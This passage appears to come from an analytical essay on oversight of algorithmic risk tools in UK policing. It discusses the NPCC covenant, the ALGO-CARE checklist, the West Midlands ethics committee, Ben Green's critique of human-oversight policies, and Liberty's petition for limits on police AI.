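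The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2023) commits forces to AI that is lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. These commitments cover how a force chooses and runs its systems, and they are too general for a constable to use when deciding what to do about a particular person.

ALGO-CARE is a more practical checklist that Oswald published in 2018 with three co-authors, including Sheena Urwin and Geoffrey Barnes of the HART project. The chiefs' council later recommended it to forces. The letters stand for advisory, lawful, granularity, ownership, challengeable, accuracy, responsible and explainable. A force using the checklist considers whether an officer retains discretion ("advisory"), whether the output is detailed enough for its purpose ("granularity"), and whether the force has the right to inspect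 and change the software ("ownership"). The force must also be able to justify the rate of false positives and negatives and to check it periodically ("accuracy").

These are good questions to ask before buying or building a tool. But a force could answer "yes, officers retain discretion" without deciding how officers should use it. HART's history also shows the limits of a checklist, since Durham gave up the tool even though the people who wrote this checklist knew it very well.

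Procedures for disagreement are easier to find in the rules of particular schemes. In IOM, police and probation override a score jointly, so the score presumably stands if they can't agree. West Yorkshire's rules call for written reasons. The College's principles, the covenant and ALGO-CARE rely on professional judgement instead. An officer who follows them will know to record a reason, but not who should check the data or how quickly, or who decides if the officer and the analyst still disagree.

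### What an ethics committee can add

Some forces ask outsiders to examine a tool before officers use it. Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, studied the West Midlands committee using its papers and 26 interviews. They concluded that a committee with diverse independent members can improve police AI and help a force understand the legal and scientific problems, but only if it has a clear function, visible support from the chief constable and the commissioner, and members who represent the community. Operational officers also have to explain how they will use a tool's output, because members cannot judge from accuracy figures alone whether an intrusion is proportionate.

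The committee only advises, and has no budget or powers of its own. Oswald has chaired it from the start and also led the research. That is a reason for some caution about the study's favourable parts, although the study disclosed her role and the committee's weaknesses.

A committee like this is well placed to ask whether a tool might treat some groups worse than others, a question South Wales Police neglected. But it can't easily tell whether officers are using their own judgement, because its members meet every three months to discuss projects, while offender managers work through names every week. Members can ask for evidence on how officers use a tool, as those in the West Midlands did, but they can't make the force collect it.

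### Can human oversight make things worse?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and found that most relied on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably. He argues that an ineffective overseer may be worse than none, because the policy makes a faulty tool look safe and, when something goes wrong, shifts the blame from those who built or bought the tool to the official who approved its output.

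British data law seems open to this criticism. The duties to inform people and let them contest a decision apply only if no human was meaningfully involved. A force can claim that a busy sergeant looking at the screen was meaningfully involved, and the person affected then loses those rights. The ICO insists that the human must do more than approve the system's output automatically, but the force is the first to judge whether its own sergeant did so, and the person on the list may never know there is anything to dispute.

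Oswald defends human oversight by arguing that some people will always have a relevant circumstance that the algorithm was not trained to handle, and that a human must be free to consider it. McCann, in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, adds that legislators and the public expect officials to exercise discretion, and that algorithms can reduce it. There is some evidence that people can use discretion well. Call workers in Allegheny, for example, often noticed when the score displayed for a family was too low.

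Kent and colleagues argue that an imperfect tool is often better than none, because the alternative is unaided judgement, whose biases are harder to inspect. Sales (2023), a Supreme Court judge, says in the lecture *Information Law and Automated Governance* that automated systems can apply rules consistently and leave a good audit trail, which could help officials to give reasons.

Green's criticism is strongest against a force that buys a weak tool and relies on officers to catch its mistakes. It is weaker where the tool works reasonably well and officers have facts that it lacks. His remedy allows for both situations. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review both. A police force would therefore have to test how officers perform with the tool, including in some cases where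 its output was wrong, instead of testing the tool alone.

The civil liberties group Liberty asks the government for some of the same things in its 2026 petition, *Demand Limits on Police AI*. It calls for independent testing before and during use, a ban on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory, and binding limits on the data police can feed into AI systems. Liberty also wants officers to be trained, every system to leave a traceable record, and an independent regulator to enforce the rules. A named person would be accountable for each AI-assisted decision, and anyone affected would have to be told and given enough information to challenge it.

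The demand for a named person would do little good by itself, because officers who already fear blame for ignoring a high score would probably defer to the scores more. It makes more sense when combined with independent testing, because the officer would then answer for their own decision and the force would answer for the quality of the tool.

Telling everyone affected would be harder. Police can't tell a man they suspect of planning a robbery that they are watching him, which is why the current law has exemptions. Kent and colleagues also warn that people who know what triggers a high score could try to hide it. That worry is reasonable for intelligence reports, but less so for a score based on convictions, which nobody can conceal from the police. Forces could, without much risk, tell most people on an IOM scheme how their score was calculated, and some of those people would probably point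 out mistakes in it.
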